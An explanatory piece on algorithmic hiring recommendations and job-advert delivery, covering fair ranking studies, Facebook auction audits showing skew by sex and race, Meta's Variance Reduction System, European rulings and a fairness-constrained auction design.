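Showing employers different people can change whom they hire. *The Effects of Algorithmic Labor Market Recommendations* (Horton, 2017) reports an experiment on an online labour market in which employers with technical vacancies filled 20 per cent more of them when the platform recommended candidates. Horton found no sign that this displaced other applicants. The platform made the recommendations to fill jobs, not to help any particular group.

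*Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2021) tested LinkedIn's simplest method. People recruited online saw lists of workers based on profiles from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help with odd jobs, and said whom they would choose for tasks including moving house, staffing an event and shopping. Fair ranking generally led people to choose more candidates from the under-represented gender, but how much it helped depended heavily on the job and the candidates' profiles.

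This makes sense if an employer weighs a candidate's place on the list against everything else in the profile. A higher place helps a candidate the employer would otherwise have overlooked much more than one the employer sees and rejects, whether because of weaker reviews or a belief that women are unsuited to moving furniture. The participants were not hiring for a real job, so the study is better evidence of why the effect varies than of how large it would be on LinkedIn.

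### Why a job advert can reach mostly men

An employer can ask Facebook to show a job advert to everyone and still reach mostly men. Whenever someone opens the site, Facebook scores the adverts that could fill the space. It multiplies what each advertiser will pay for a result, such as a click, by the predicted chance that this person will provide it, then adds a measure of the advert's quality. Facebook shows the advert with the highest score.

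Suppose an employer will pay £1 a click for an advert for drivers, and Facebook predicts that 3 per cent of men and 2 per cent of women will click. Showing the advert is then worth 3p for a man and 2p for a woman. If a competing advert from a shop is worth 2.5p for either and the two adverts are of equal quality, the driving advert is shown to all of the men and none of the women, although their predicted click rates differ by only one percentage point.

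Competition can produce the same result without any prediction about who likes driving. If the job advert is worth 3p for everyone, but the shop's is worth 4p for women and 2p for men, women again see only the shop's advert. *Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) found evidence of this by running an advert for science and technology careers in 191 countries. Over 20 per cent more men than women saw it, although women who saw it were more likely to click. Showing adverts to women cost more because other advertisers were competing to reach them.

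*Discrimination through Optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments in which researchers ran Facebook adverts for different jobs with the same targeting and budget. In the most extreme cases, Facebook showed adverts for supermarket cashiers to an audience that was 85 per cent women, and adverts for lumber jobs to one that was 90 per cent men and 72 per cent white. Facebook reported viewers' sex but not their race, so the researchers used voter records to target white people in some areas and Black people in others, then inferred viewers' race from their area.

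These differences might partly reflect who is qualified for each job. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) accounted for this by comparing adverts for pairs of jobs that need similar qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women. For example, delivery drivers for Domino's are mostly men, while those for Instacart include more women. On Facebook, men made up a larger share of the audience for the Domino's advert than for the Instacart one. The researchers found no such gap on LinkedIn, so advert auctions do not necessarily produce one.

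### Meta's correction and two European rulings

In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook, settled a US government lawsuit over housing adverts and agreed to change how it delivered them. Its Variance Reduction System, launched in January 2023 and later extended to job and credit adverts, compares the people who have seen an advert with the people the advertiser targeted. If women are half of the target audience but only 35 per cent of viewers, the system adjusts its bids to reach more women. It does the same for race, which Meta estimates statistically for groups of viewers.

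The settlement required that, by the end of 2023, the gap by sex be no more than 10 per cent for 91.7 per cent of the housing adverts it covered, and the gap by estimated race be no more than 10 per cent for 81 per cent of them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that the system reduced the gaps. The system also raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people.

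The researchers point out that the settlement allows levelling down. If 600 men and 400 women see a job advert, Meta could close the gap by showing it to 200 fewer men, without showing it to any more women. The settlement also counts how many times an advert appears rather than how many people see it, so showing it repeatedly to the same women would improve the figures. The researchers tested a simpler alternative that reached more people in every group at lower cost, which suggests that the extra cost is avoidable.

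Meta built the system for the United States, but equality bodies in Europe have reached similar conclusions about its adverts. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had discriminated by sex when showing job adverts to Dutch Facebook users. In October 2025 France's Defender of Rights found indirect discrimination and gave Meta three months to say what it would do. Both cases drew on tests by the campaign group Global Witness, whose French advert for preschool teachers reached an audience that was more than 90 per cent female. Neither body can force Meta to comply, but their reasoning could help people who sue.

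### An auction with a fairness condition

A platform could instead build the fairness requirement into the auction. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2019), in *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions*, design an auction that earns as much as possible while giving each advertiser a suitable mix of viewers. It uses a standard method to convert each bid into the revenue the platform can expect from it, then adds or subtracts an amount that depends on the advertiser and the viewer's group. The highest total wins. For example, a job advert that reaches too few women gets a bonus when the viewer is a woman. Advertisers still have no reason to misstate what a viewer is worth to them, because the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won.

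In the example with the shop, suppose there are 100 men and 100 women and advertisers pay what they bid. Without a fairness rule, the platform earns 300p from the employer for the men and 400p from the shop for the women. If each advert must reach equal numbers of men and women, the platform earns 600p however it divides people between the two adverts, a loss of 14 per cent. If the shop valued women at 3.1p and men at 2.9p, the loss would be less than 2 per cent. Fairness costs the platform most when advertisers disagree strongly about whose attention is valuable, which is also when an ordinary auction separates the groups most completely.

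In tests on bids from Yahoo's search auctions, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi achieved equal coverage with a minor loss of revenue. The data contained search terms but not the searchers' sex or race, so the tests give only a rough idea of how much revenue a site like Facebook would lose.

### Hires by group

Most of these studies stop before anyone gets a job, and those that continue seldom compare protected groups.

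| Study | Latest stage measured | Comparison of groups |
|---|---|---|
| *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* | Hires, but very few | Left to future work |
| Behaghel and colleagues | Hires | No significant differences |
| Altmann and colleagues | Earnings | By time unemployed and job prospects |
| Geyik and colleagues | Messages to candidates | Gender of the people listed |
| Sühr and colleagues | Choices in a simulation | Gender of the people chosen |
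| Facebook audits | Adverts shown | Sex and sometimes race |

The changes also tend to have much larger effects on what people see than on what happens to them. LinkedIn nearly tripled the number of representative searches without a noticeable change in recruiters' messages, and the new French models doubled the application rate, but it was still below 1 per cent. A platform that reports only exposure may therefore make a change look more important than it is.

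Even the largest trial could easily have missed an unfair result. Behaghel and colleagues estimated that their emails raised short-term hiring by 0.14 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.08. If men and women were equally numerous and all the benefit went to men, men would gain 0.28 points and women nothing. The standard error of that difference would be about 0.16, so the gap would be only 1.75 standard errors, below the usual threshold for significance of 1.96. They found no significant differences between groups, but this is weak evidence that the emails helped men and women equally. If a new ranking raised hiring by twice as much and all the benefit again went to men, a trial of the same size would probably detect the gap.
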